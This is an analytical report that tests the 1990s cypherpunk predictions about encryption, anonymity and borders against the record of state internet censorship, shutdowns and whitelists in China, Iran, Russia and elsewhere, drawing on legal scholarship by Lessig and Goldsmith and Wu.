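# Cleverness against physical power: the cypherpunk predictions and the record of state control over digital networks

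## The question and how a network can be controlled

Digital control is a government's ability to decide what people on its territory can read, send and pay for over computer networks. Most governments exercise some of it, and the amount is growing. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), the yearly survey by the American organisation Freedom House, found that internet freedom had fallen worldwide for the sixteenth year in a row. Wherever governments impose such controls, some people try to get round them, and a few are very good at it. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists, predicted that skilled evaders would prevail over governments. China, Russia, Iran and other autocracies have since worked to prevent this.

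In this report, cleverness means skill at finding technical or strategic ways round an obstacle, considered apart from the force or resources its holder commands. Physical power means the ability, backed by force, to seize people, equipment and places, or to cut cables and electricity. States can use both, because they hire engineers too. In *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023) describe a running competition between censors and the people who build evasion tools, and note that censors often buy commercial filtering products. China, Iran and Russia all analyse traffic to identify the relay servers that evaders use, according to the background section of *CensorLess* (2026), a paper on one such tool.

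When a government blocks a tool, it relies both on an official who can order a telephone company to install a filter and on an engineer who can work out what the filter should look for. Evading the block also depends on physical facts, since a server abroad is useful mainly because the censor's police cannot walk into the building. Cases that involve only technical skill or only physical power are rare. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a technical guide for the digital-rights group Access Now, describes one that involved only physical power. In May 2019, while results of Malawi's elections were being sent to the electoral commission, somebody cut the fibre-optic cables with an axe, and no software could have sent a message through them after that.

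### Three levels of success

People who argue about censorship often judge success at different levels. At the individual level, the question is whether a single determined expert gets a message through. At the population level, it is whether most people do. At the political level, it is whether the outcome changes, for example whether a government falls or an election goes the other way.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A government blocks foreign news sites and messaging apps in the week before an election. A network engineer in the capital has rented a server abroad and disguised her connection to it as ordinary web browsing. On polling night she sends out a film of officials stuffing a ballot box, and a foreign newspaper publishes it within the hour. Of ten million voters, perhaps forty thousand have the tools to open the newspaper's site. State television ignores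 the film, the election commission certifies the count and the president stays in office. A cypherpunk and an interior minister could both call this a victory, because the engineer won outright at the individual level, where the state tried and failed to stop her message, but lost at the political level.

The levels also differ in how much evidence they require. One message that arrives is enough to settle the individual level. The population level needs surveys or traffic counts, and the political level needs a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), Access Now's annual count of shutdowns, records that Uganda's government cut internet access and blocked social media around the elections of early 2026, and that the president now has a seventh term. It also mentions reports of fraud, so the cut may have contributed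 little. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* goes further and states that there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals. That is a bold claim from an organisation that promotes an open internet, and evidence would probably be scarce even if shutdowns worked, because nobody can rerun an election with the network left on.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone taps a link to a foreign news site. The phone sends a radio signal to the nearest mast, and a cable carries it to the mobile operator, which in this example is also the internet service provider. The phone has only the site's name and needs a number, the IP address, to reach it. It first sends the name to a resolver, a directory computer usually run by the provider, which returns the number. The phone's request for the page then crosses the national backbone, the trunk lines that carry much of a country's traffic, to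 an international gateway, where the country's network joins foreign ones. A land or submarine cable carries the request on to a server in a data centre abroad. The page comes back in small pieces called packets.

A state can act at almost every point on that path, beginning with the phone. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) gives the example of South Korea, which in 2015 required telecommunications companies to install a filtering app on phones sold to people under 19. Zhang and Sastry use "chokepoint" to mean a place through which a great deal of information passes and where control is therefore most effective. App stores are also chokepoints, and Zhang and Sastry report that Chinese ones offer only a few VPN apps, all approved by the government.

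A state can control a network very locally through its masts and electricity supply. Early in the Syrian uprising, staff at Access Now's helpline saw the authorities repeatedly turn off the power in districts where a protest was due. People who contacted the same helpline reported that Malaysian authorities switched off the masts serving key polling stations in Borneo in May 2013.

Internet providers matter more than gateways for everyday censorship. Hall and colleagues observe that providers are easy for a government to list and fall plainly within its jurisdiction. Providers can also single out every customer's domestic and foreign traffic, whereas a filter at the gateway misses traffic between two people inside the country. The number of gateways also varies by country. When Björksten wrote, all of Tunisia's internet traffic ran through a single submarine cable, which made a complete cut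 simple. Each additional link makes a complete cut more work.

Governments cannot reach a foreign server, at least at first. Björksten describes an indirect method, in which they block a platform at the gateway until its owner agrees to place servers inside the country, where local law and police apply.

Satellite internet bypasses the mast, the provider and the gateway, but it still needs a dish on the ground. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 deliberate cuts of satellite service in seven countries in 2025, up from four cuts in 2024. The methods they list for conflict zones include seizing terminals and jamming radio signals.

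### What encryption hides

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the holder of the right key can read. Websites use it through HTTPS, which hides the contents of a page and the part of its address after the site's name. When a reader opens eff.org/deeplinks, for example, the provider can read "eff.org" but nothing after the slash, according to *How to: Understand and Circumvent Network Censorship*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

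The site's name stays visible because the browser normally sends it in its opening message, before encryption begins, in a field called Server Name Indication. The browser has to include the name because many sites can share one IP address. The IP addresses at both ends also have to be readable so that the equipment along the way can deliver the packets. Packet sizes and timing are visible too, and they differ between, for instance, a video and a page of text.

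Engineers have since found ways to encrypt the name as well. In 2020 China began to block every connection that used an early version of the technique. Hall and colleagues note that such a block is certain to hit lawful traffic, but that a censor may accept this while few people in the country use the technique. Lawful or useful traffic that a censor blocks along with its target is called collateral damage, and fear of causing it restrains even strong censors. China once blocked all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for three days because of one repository. EFF explains that China now leaves GitHub open, even though the site hosts anti-government newsletters, because Chinese software developers need it for their work.

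A virtual private network, or VPN, hides which sites a user visits. Software on the phone encrypts all its traffic and sends it to a server run by the VPN company, usually in another country, and that server fetches the pages. The local provider can see encrypted data going to the server, but not which sites the user is visiting. The user has to trust the VPN company, which can keep records of those sites. A state can also discover the server's address and block it. According to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*, Freedom House found that authorities in 21 of the 72 countries it covers had tried to block VPNs or other tools for reaching blocked sites. Feldstein, a scholar of digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that VPNs help most when a government blocks particular sites and leaves the general connection running, a limit that better software cannot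 remove.

### Blocking, inspecting and cutting off

Address blocking is the simplest kind of interference. The provider keeps a list of forbidden IP addresses and discards packets going to or from them. The method is crude, because unrelated sites may share an address, but it works whether or not the traffic is encrypted, and users have to go through another server to get past it. The provider can also tamper with the directory, by having its resolver return a false address for a forbidden name, or none. Turkey tried this against Twitter and YouTube in March 2014. Users could avoid the false answers by switching to a foreign resolver, which took little expertise, and for a short time the block failed at the population level, as Twitter's popularity in the country rose. Turkish providers then blocked the IP addresses, and later intercepted requests to the foreign resolvers too.

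Deep packet inspection examines the contents and patterns of traffic as well as its address. Providers usually run it on a copy of the data to avoid slowing the original, and when the system finds something forbidden, it can send forged messages that make both ends close the connection. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports a test of this from June 2025, in which researchers opened encrypted connections from Iran to a number of sites. When the opening message contained the name instagram.com, the connection broke off before the two computers had exchanged any certificate; with google.com it completed normally. Encryption protected the contents of the page but did not hide which site the user was trying to reach. Hall and colleagues call deep packet inspection the most powerful way of identifying traffic and also one of the most expensive.

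Users often cannot tell that any of this is happening. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (2025) reports that censors increasingly break the connection instead of displaying a notice that the site is forbidden, as they once did. Filtering can also vary between networks. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, describes several layers of filtering that some Iranian networks apply almost completely and others hardly at all.

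A government can also slow a service down until people give up on it. Russian officials speak of "restricting the work" of a service, and have used the phrase about the messaging app Telegram. Slowing a service is a form of friction, meaning cost, delay or inconvenience that deters most people without making access impossible. Friction may greatly reduce how many people use a service, even though a determined expert will put up with it.

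A shutdown is a deliberate cut of internet or mobile service to a region or a whole country. Engineers can carry one out by switching equipment off or by withdrawing the routing announcements that tell other networks how to reach the country's own. Published counts of shutdowns are hard to compare because their definitions differ. Access Now includes the blocking of a platform such as WhatsApp because people use it mainly to talk to one another. Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* requires that a significant group of people lose internet access itself. Rosson and Anthonio count 313 shutdowns in 52 countries for 2025, while the Internet Society lists 69 in eight countries between October 2025 and late October 2026. Rosson and Anthonio count 19 in Russia in 2025, while the monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 11,900 mobile outages there in seven months, according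 to Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*. Na Svyazi presumably treats each local outage as a separate event.

Hall and colleagues consider disconnection the crudest technique and also the most effective. They describe it as a last resort that censors rarely sustain for long, because the country loses everything else the internet provides. That judgement dates from 2023 and may already be too optimistic. Rosson and Anthonio found 75 shutdowns in 33 countries that continued from 2025 into 2026, although their total includes blocked platforms.

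A whitelist does less damage than a full shutdown. Unlike an ordinary blocklist, which stops only what the state has forbidden, it stops everything the state has not approved. States can approve kinds of traffic or particular sites. In the Iranian tests of June 2025, only name look-ups and ordinary web connections got out of the country, and common VPN traffic got no reply. Russia approves sites. In March 2026, after a week of disruption to mobile internet in Moscow, operators began to let through only approved sites, according to the Kyiv Independent, whose account relies on unnamed sources in the Russian press. Muscovites bought pagers and walkie-talkies, and sales of printed atlases and guidebooks rose by a reported 48 per cent on the week before.

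Russia's whitelist includes the state services portal, the national fast-payment system, the search company Yandex and the online shop Ozon. City residents can therefore keep paying bills and ordering goods while the rest of the internet is cut off, and the government avoids part of the economic damage that used to make shutdowns unattractive. Traffic can get past a blocklist by not resembling anything forbidden, but to get past a whitelist it has to resemble, or pass through, something on the list. Some banned material does get through on whitelisted sites, and in August 2026 the digital development ministry began to act against sites that carried it, including those with advertisements for VPNs, as Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports. By November the list held more than 900 services, and the minister, Maksut Shadayev, told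 an industry forum that it had almost reached the technical limits of the mobile operators and could not grow forever, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

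## The case that governments could not control digital life

Timothy May, a retired engineer from the chip maker Intel, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, the cypherpunks' founding text, in 1988. He read it aloud at their first meeting in September 1992 and posted it to the mailing list two months later. May (1992) predicted that people would soon trade and talk over networks without learning one another's legal names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax, regulate and keep secrets. He thought ten years of faster computers would make this "essentially unstoppable". He called the result crypto-anarchy, a society in which encryption and untraceable money leave governments unable to tax or regulate.

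Not everyone on the list wanted that. *Cypherpunk*, a glossary entry in the journal Internet Policy Review, describes subscribers who ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists. Most of them did trust software more than politics. In February 1995, while the list was discussing bills before Congress, a subscriber named Wei Dai tried to state the common belief in *law vs technology*. Dai (1995) wrote that every government sooner or later tries to gain more control over its subjects, so lobbying was useful mainly for delaying a crackdown until privacy technology had matured and spread. After that, he wrote, no government could succeed. He added that he might have misjudged the others' views. His version is among the boldest because it makes no exception for governments that ignore their courts and jail their critics.

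### The argument in six premises

The argument is scattered over manifestos, essays and e-mails. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Anyone with an ordinary computer can encrypt a message cheaply, and nobody can feasibly break the encryption.
2. Networks cross borders, and a government's laws mostly do not.
3. Copying information costs almost nothing.
4. Once one expert has written a tool that works, everyone can use it.
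5. Police cannot use force against people they cannot identify.
6. No government can afford to do without the network.

If all six hold, a government can no longer decide what people on its territory read, send and pay for.

The premise about encryption depends on mathematics from the 1970s. Until then, two people who wanted to write in secret first had to exchange a key by a safe route, such as a courier. Public-key encryption removed that step. Breaker's *The Wild, Baffling, and Sometimes Terrifying History of Crypto-Anarchy* (2018) credits the British mathematician Clifford Cocks with the idea in 1973 and three professors at MIT with the first workable version, RSA, in 1977.

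A small example shows how RSA works. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, multiplies them to get 55, and publishes 55 along with another number, 3. To send her the number 7, a stranger works out 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver keeps a secret number, 27, chosen because 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. She raises 13 to the 27th power and divides by 55, and the remainder is 7 again. An eavesdropper can easily split 55 into 5 and 11 and then work out the 27. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

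May (1994), in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, claimed that all the computing power in the universe could not break such encryption. This claim was too strong, because no mathematician has proved that factoring large numbers must be hard, and a big enough quantum computer would make it easy. But the cypherpunks only needed a message to be much easier to encrypt than to read without the key, and RSA achieved that.

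Eric Hughes, who founded the group with May and John Gilmore, explained in January 1994 why the gap mattered politically. *Mining the Cyphernomicon for Gold*, a set of extracts from May's long compendium of questions and answers, quotes his argument that a state can secretly install listening equipment and hear everything with little effort. Getting the same information out of people with "bludgeons and pharmaceuticals" would take far more labour and equipment, and would turn the public against the police. On this reasoning, encryption does not have to protect every individual, because police may still beat a password out of one suspect, but doing that to millions would take too much labour and provoke too much opposition. This is probably the best version of the argument, since it accepts that states have physical power and claims only that it is hard to use on a whole population.

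May also explained why tapping every wire would not stop private communication. He called a computer or a link transparent if outsiders could see into it, and opaque if they could not. If the law made all links transparent but left people their private computers, users would encrypt on their own machines before anything reached the wire, and the links would in effect be opaque too. To stop private communication, a government would have to make nearly all links and computers transparent, including foreign ones. South Korea's compulsory filtering app on teenagers' phones is a small step in that direction.

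Borders also limit governments. Hughes (1993), in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, wrote that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border "and the arm of its violence". May described how people could exploit this by moving a transaction to the country with the most convenient law. For example, when a Canadian judge forbade the press to report the details of a murder case, Canadians could read about it on computers in other countries. May thought that even in a much harsher state, Iran, the Ayatollah was as powerless to stop a discussion group as the President of France was to stop people abusing the French language in one.

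### Copies, tools and hidden names

Gilmore is the source of the movement's best-known sentence: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021) traces it in print to September 1993. Gilmore was originally talking about Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups in which each computer passed messages on to others. In a 2007 interview for Giganews' *John Gilmore*, he gave the example of a site that receives three feeds. If one feed leaves out a forbidden message, it still arrives through the other two, just as it would if the first feed had lost power.

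The internet's routing is less helpful. It sends packets around a failed cable or computer, but Gilmore conceded, in a note that Quote Investigator reproduces, that it does not send them around selective censorship. Deep packet inspection is selective in this sense, so routing does not help against it. Gilmore later said that his phrase about the Net routing around censorship had come to include the people who use the network and copy whatever someone threatens to suppress. That is a claim about human behaviour, and it holds only where people have the means and the courage to make copies.

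Reason's *New World War* describes an example of such copying from the 1990s, when critics of the Church of Scientology posted long extracts from its secret scriptures, and sometimes whole texts, to a Usenet group that carried more than 2,700 postings a week. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, generalised from such cases in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He told governments that people could now reproduce and distribute any creation of the human mind endlessly at no cost. He named China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States as countries that were putting up "guard posts" against liberty, and predicted that the posts would not last long.

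Software is information too, so an expert can give away a method of evasion as easily as a text. Hughes wrote that cypherpunks publish their code for anyone in the world to use, and that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system. If he was right, once one person works out how to get past the censor, a million others can soon do the same by downloading the result.

May's own essay gives reasons to doubt this. A member of the list had written a trial version of digital cash called Magic Money, and many cypherpunks found it too difficult, even though they were more technically skilled than most users. May expected "a new kind of elitism", in which people comfortable with the tools would escape taxes and restrictions that others could not. He also thought a wholesale move to life in cyberspace was at least decades away. A state might tolerate such an elite for a long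 time, and the cypherpunks mostly did not ask how many people would have to evade its control before the government was noticeably affected.

The technology for hiding identities was the anonymous remailer, a computer that removes the sender's name from an e-mail and forwards it. A careful user chains several together, encrypting the message for the last remailer and then adding a layer of encryption for each earlier one, back to the first. Each machine removes one layer, which reveals only the next address, so only the first receives the sender's address and only the last receives the final recipient's. In December 1994 May counted about 20 such remailers and saw no reason why there should not be hundreds within a few years. The programmer who wrote Magic Money had used them so well that nobody on the list knew who he was, although he signed his messages with a cryptographic key that proved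 they all came from the same person.

Dispersed systems were also supposed to protect their makers. Ian Clarke, an Irish programmer, built a file-sharing network called Freenet around 2000 and designed it so that he could not control it. He told the journalist who later wrote Breaker's history that he could not shut it down even with a gun to his head. A threat is useless if the person threatened cannot comply, although that person may still be hurt.

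How much of life this would protect was less clear. Barlow declared his online self immune to governments but conceded that they would go on ruling his body. In a message quoted by *crypto anarchy*, an online account of the movement, May wrote that hidden membership of a community reduces physical coercion, but that people would still live much of their lives in the physical world. In January 1996 an anonymous subscriber proposed "weak cryptoanarchy", the idea that cryptography lets people form communities immune to force and that existing governments need not collapse. In *Re: weak cryptoanarchy*, May (1996) replied that his essay had anticipated the point. The weak claim is easier to defend than the manifesto, but it accepts that the state would keep its police and most of its taxes.

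The remaining premise concerns a government willing to shut off the network entirely. May argued that trade depended too much on the network for any country to disconnect. He wrote that even the Soviet Union had been unable to do so, though its networks were far behind those of the West. The whole case depends heavily on this early form of the argument from collateral damage. Encryption, copies and remailers are useless without a connection, so the cypherpunks needed governments to value the connection more than control. May allowed that "draconian steps" against computers and communications channels could still make a difference, but he did not expect them.

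### Violence, taxes and territory

James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times of London, turned these ideas into a theory of history. They argued that the power of governments depends on how much can be gained by violence, and that computing was reducing that gain. A reader who posted long extracts from their book on a forum for the cryptocurrency Peercoin summarises the theory as follows. Hunter-gatherers could walk away from a fight, so there was little to gain by violence. Farmers and factory owners could not move their land and machinery, so anyone able to seize or protect that property could charge a lot. A software company can move to another country, and encrypted money can move even faster, so there is again little to gain by violence.

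Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997), in *The Sovereign Individual*, expected much of the world's commerce to move into cyberspace after 2000, where governments would have no more power than they have over the bottom of the sea. Income tax would then, they argued, become voluntary in practice. They calculated that paying $5,000 of tax a year for forty years costs an investor who earns 10 per cent about $2.2 million, and that an American in the top 1 per cent of taxpayers loses $55 million compared with living in a country without income tax. They reasoned that most people would act to save that much. They expected governments to respond with confiscation, sabotage and even hostage-taking, but thought these methods would work only for a time, if at all.

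The sums explain reasonably well why the rich would want to escape, but whether they can depends on how much of their wealth can leave and whether they are willing to leave with it. A Toronto dentist can encrypt her savings, but her patients, house and equipment remain in the city.

May was just as confident about taxes. In a conversation published in 1994 by Kevin Kelly, the editor of Wired magazine, and kept in Elon University's database of predictions, May said that encryption "nukes tax collection". Kelly suggested that the tax authorities would answer each new disguise with a new form of surveillance. May dismissed this, saying "Encryption always wins." May was answering only about encryption, but Kelly had asked about disguising transactions, which also involves banks, shops and people who might reveal them. In his essay of the same year, May was more cautious and called digital money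 the weakest link in the scheme. Bitcoin was designed to fix that weakness fourteen years later.

The lawyers David Johnson and David Post reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Law And Borders* (1996), they argued that global networks undermine both the feasibility and the legitimacy of laws based on territory. Part of their argument was that borders on land give notice, because a traveller who crosses one sees signposts and knows that different rules now apply. Online, they thought, the link between an act and a physical place breaks down. They proposed that cyberspace, behind its own boundary of screens and passwords, should develop its own law and legal institutions, and they hoped that territorial governments might learn to defer to these.

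Legitimacy is a good argument to make to a judge, and it may persuade a government that wants to be fair, but it gives no protection against a government that does not care. Such a government can also put filters on the cables at its border, which would mark the border online where no marker existed before.

### How the encryption dispute of the 1990s ended

These predictions attracted more attention because the people making them were then on the winning side of a fight with the United States government. According to Breaker, after RSA was released, the National Security Agency, America's electronic eavesdropping service, moved to have it classed as a munition, so that distributing it required special permission. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann, alarmed by a draft surveillance bill that would have required back doors in private communications, released PGP, a free program that brought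 public-key encryption to home computers. *Cypherpunk* recounts that he wanted strong encryption to become so common that nobody could reverse its spread.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government obtain the key for each device, an arrangement known as key escrow. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T and a member of the cypherpunk list, found a flaw that let users block the government's access while still using the chip to encrypt. The plan failed soon afterwards.

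The export rules lasted longer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method and asked the State Department whether it counted as a munition. Officials said it did, and he sued. In 1999 an appeals court ruled in his favour because source code is a form of expression. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

The cypherpunks could claim part of this victory. Blaze's discovery showed cleverness at work, as one outsider embarrassed an agency with thousands of specialists. PGP had also spread abroad while the rules were still in force, much as Hughes would have predicted. But software companies that wanted to sell secure products to foreign customers also played a part, as did civil-liberties lawyers who argued in court and in Washington. Dai had seen that kind of work as a way to gain time, but it proved much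 more important than that.

The kind of government involved matters even more. The United States was a democracy whose officials obeyed the courts and whose economy stood to gain from encryption. Bernstein could write to the State Department, disagree with its answer and take it to court without being locked up. In a country where judges answer to the ruler, he would probably not have sent the letter. The dispute is good evidence that a government bound by law finds it hard to hold back a useful technology, but it provides very little evidence about what China or Iran could do.

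### From the mailing list to the White House

Many people outside the movement drew the larger conclusion anyway. Barlow's declaration spread rapidly from site to site, according to Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*. In Schneier on Security's *Internet Censorship* (2008), a review of a book on filtering, the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls Gilmore's remark and adds "we believed him". Some people had doubts at the time. In the introduction to *net.wars*, a book on the online disputes of 1993 to 1996, the author recalls repeatedly hearing theories that the network would sweep away the existing world, but thought this far from certain because of inertia.

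By 2000 the American president was expressing the same belief. On 8 March Bill Clinton gave a speech urging Congress to grant China permanent normal trading status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, said that the number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year and would probably pass 20 million in the next. He acknowledged that the Chinese government was trying to crack down on the internet, but drew laughter by wishing it good luck and comparing the attempt to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

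Clinton shared two of the cypherpunks' assumptions, although he had no interest in crypto-anarchy and his administration had proposed the Clipper chip. He too believed that China could not filter the network effectively and that it needed the network too much to refuse it. He added a third assumption, that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* treats the speech as the clearest statement of his theory that trade would liberalise China over time. Clinton did caution that joining the World Trade Organization would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. He cited the crackdown as evidence for his view, saying it proved how much the new technology threatened the existing order. It could equally have been a sign that the government meant to keep control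 and was starting early.

### Six predictions to check

The texts contain many prophecies too vague to test, such as the coming civilisation of the mind. These six are specific enough:

1. May predicted that no government would be able to break strong encryption, whatever computing power it had. Police who seize an unlocked phone have not refuted this, but routine decryption of intercepted messages by attacking the cipher itself would.
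2. Barlow predicted that border filters, including those of China and Russia, would keep unwanted material out for a short time at most. Filters that still keep most of the population away from banned sites decades later would count against him.
3. May predicted that no country could afford to disconnect itself from the network. A government that cuts the connection for weeks and survives the cost would be a counterexample.
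4. May predicted that dealings over networks would be untraceable, and Hughes that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system. Regular arrests of people who used such systems competently, or the closure of the systems themselves, would count against them.
5. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that soon after 2000 anyone who still paid income tax at the rates of the 1990s would be doing so by choice. Tax receipts can settle this.
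6. Clinton predicted that liberty would spread in the new century "by cell phone and cable modem", and that this could change China profoundly. An autocracy that puts most of its people online and gives up none of its power would be evidence against him.

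## The case that force and ownership of the wires decide

The opposing case starts from the fact that every network consists of machines and cables that somebody owns, in places that some government rules. *Taming the Web*, a 2001 MIT Technology Review article by the science journalist Charles Mann, used this argument against three popular beliefs: that the internet is too international to control, too interconnected, and too full of hackers. These beliefs roughly match the cypherpunks' premises about borders, copying and shared tools. Mann thought the first two beliefs were wrong, and called the third "likely to be correct" but probably irrelevant. Most of his examples come from the music industry's fight against file-sharing, so they involve companies and courts more often than censors.

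### Borders, copies and hackers

Swaptor, a music-swapping service, had anonymous founders and a post-office box on the Caribbean island of Nevis, which had not ratified the relevant copyright treaties. But the island's only high-capacity cable could not carry the traffic of a large file-swapping service. Mann assumed this was why Swaptor kept its index on five servers in Virginia, which a software engineer found for him in a few minutes with free tools. Even if a company did operate from abroad, its owners could not safely visit the United States, and a court there might seize any money it sent to American firms. Mann also expected a treaty then under negotiation in The Hague to let any country apply its laws to any site available there, but governments never agreed on it in that form.

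Frank Fiore, a columnist for the computing site InformIT, replied soon afterwards in *Frank Remarks*, pointing out that a country wanting any online trade must leave port 443 open, because websites use it for encrypted connections. A censor could not tell an encrypted purchase from an encrypted newspaper. To cope with low-capacity cables, Fiore proposed spreading the load over many copies of a site. And because a dial-up connection received a new address each time, someone could announce in a chat channel where a file would be for the next hour, and then disappear.

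The point about port 443 is a technical version of the argument from collateral damage, and evaders still depend on it when they disguise their traffic as ordinary browsing. The chat channel is a weaker idea, because a censor can join it too. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, made the same objection when Cambridge researchers claimed in 2006 to have defeated China's filters, telling the science editor Greg Ross in an interview that if users in China could find the software, so could the government. This objection is convincing for an address announced to everybody, but much less so for addresses that a service hands out a few at a time or changes faster than the censor can block them.

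On interconnection, Mann examined Gnutella, a file-sharing program that at first seemed to prove Hughes's claim that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. Two programmers at a firm owned by America Online released it in March 2000. America Online withdrew it within hours, but thousands of people had already downloaded it, and amateurs rebuilt it and posted their own versions. Gnutella had no central computer that anyone could unplug or shut down with a lawsuit. Each machine passed a search on to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs.

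Passing on all these searches was too much for home connections. A typical search took up only 70 bytes, but each neighbour could send ten a second, or 5,600 bits. Ten neighbours could therefore fill a 56-kilobit modem with other people's searches. Programmers solved the problem by routing traffic through the faster machines, adding large servers that indexed the files nearby, and keeping lists of who was online. "We've put back almost everything that people think we've left out," said Gene Kan, who ran a similar project at Sun Microsystems. A court could find these larger machines and order their internet providers to act. Mann noted that China and Saudi Arabia had already used providers in a similar way for political ends.

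The technical half of this argument is dated. Engineers later found ways to search a network without a central index or a flood of messages, and BitTorrent, a file-sharing system still in operation, uses one of them. Mann's point about providers has held up better, because everyone on a dispersed network still has to reach it through a provider.

Mann conceded most on hackers. In September 2000 a consortium of nearly 200 technology firms and record labels challenged the public to break its protection against music copying, and at least four teams did so within three weeks. Mann did not expect other software locks to do much better, but he thought control could move into hardware. Anyone can copy a program that defeats a lock, but if the lock is in a chip, each user has to alter a machine. "I can't write a program that solders new connections onto a chip for you," a security consultant told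 him. If manufacturers refused to build such locks, one legal scholar expected Congress to require them, much as it requires pollution controls in cars. The cypherpunks' premise that everyone can use one expert's tool would then fail, even if the expert broke the lock.

One of Mann's examples supports his argument less than he thought. Stephen King published *Riding the Bullet* in March 2000 in one version for computers and another for a dedicated reading device. According to Mann, the text of the computer version was circulating on the internet within three days, while nobody ever cracked the other version, because the device could not run a second program alongside the book. But readers could get the same words from the cracked version, so the device's lock protected very little. A single leak can make a text permanently available, whereas a tool for getting past a censor has to keep working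 every day on each user's phone. Locks in hardware or in an app store could therefore be more useful to a censor than to a record company.

Mann feared that people who insisted nobody could control the internet were leaving corporations to write its rules.

### Code as a design decision

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, had already made the general argument in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). In the 1990s it was hard to tell who somebody online was, where they were or what they were sending. Lessig argued that engineers had designed the internet that way and could design it differently, though many people took this to be the nature of networks. He compared two universities whose networks ran on the same internet protocols. At Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and go online anonymously. At Harvard, users had to register the machine first, so the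 university could link the machine's activity to a name.

Such changes make a government's work easier, because it can give orders to a few companies that write code or run equipment instead of to millions of users. A 1994 law required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. Lessig expected businesses to make many of the other changes without orders, since a shop wants to know who is paying. Encryption could even help identify people, because the mathematics used to hide a message can also be used to prove who signed it.

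Engineers can also redesign a network to hide its users, as they did when they spread HTTPS and began to encrypt site names. Lessig showed that the internet's early freedom was a reversible choice. Whether a government can reverse that choice depends on whether it can reach the people who make it.

### Companies within reach

Jack Goldsmith had been arguing since the 1990s that states can usually enforce territorial law online. His article *Against Cyberanarchy* uses the example of Digitalbook.com, an American company that faces regulation in England and Singapore. Skeptics said the company could send its data into both countries from somewhere beyond their reach. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Goldsmith and Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, answered that a state can often ignore the distant sender and put pressure on someone within its borders.

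*Enforcing Law Online*, a review by the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2007), summarises the cases in Goldsmith and Wu's book. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching the Nazi goods on its auction site. Yahoo protested that it could not do this without removing the goods for everyone, but it owned assets in France that the authorities could seize, and it took the auctions down. Most such pressure falls on intermediaries, the internet providers, search engines and card companies that stand between a sender and a user. A government that cannot find the seller of banned goods can tell a search engine to omit him from its results and a card company to refuse his payments. Users can get round these measures, but most do not, and Goldsmith and Wu considered that good enough.

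HavenCo tested the argument by trying to operate beyond governments' reach. Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) describes how its American founders moved in 2000 to a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast, which its occupier had declared the sovereign Principality of Sealand. They planned to keep servers there for speech that governments disliked. Kerr reports that the haven failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based on it. Britain did not have to seize the platform. In a guest post for The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Grimmelmann wrote that HavenCo had set out to undermine all sorts of laws while taking law itself too much for granted. Its safety depended on other countries respecting Sealand's claim to sovereignty.

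Another case concerns Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had managed the internet's master list of names and addresses since 1977 under a contract with the Defense Department. In 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional root servers, which hold copies of the list, to treat his own machine as the authority, and all eight agreed at once. Kerr calls the episode ambiguous, but Postel may have been trying to take over the system. A White House official then threatened to sue him and his employer unless he handed control back, and the threat ended the matter despite Postel's skill and the other engineers' loyalty to him.

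Goldsmith and Wu concluded that physical coercion by governments "remains far more important than anyone expected", and thought that people online often want it. The auction site eBay at first relied on trust between strangers, but as it grew it came to depend on binding contracts and a security staff of 800 who worked closely with the police. It had stayed out of Russia, where it could not count on the courts. Davidson and Rees-Mogg imagined business escaping from governments, but a business that escaped all of them would have nobody to enforce its contracts.

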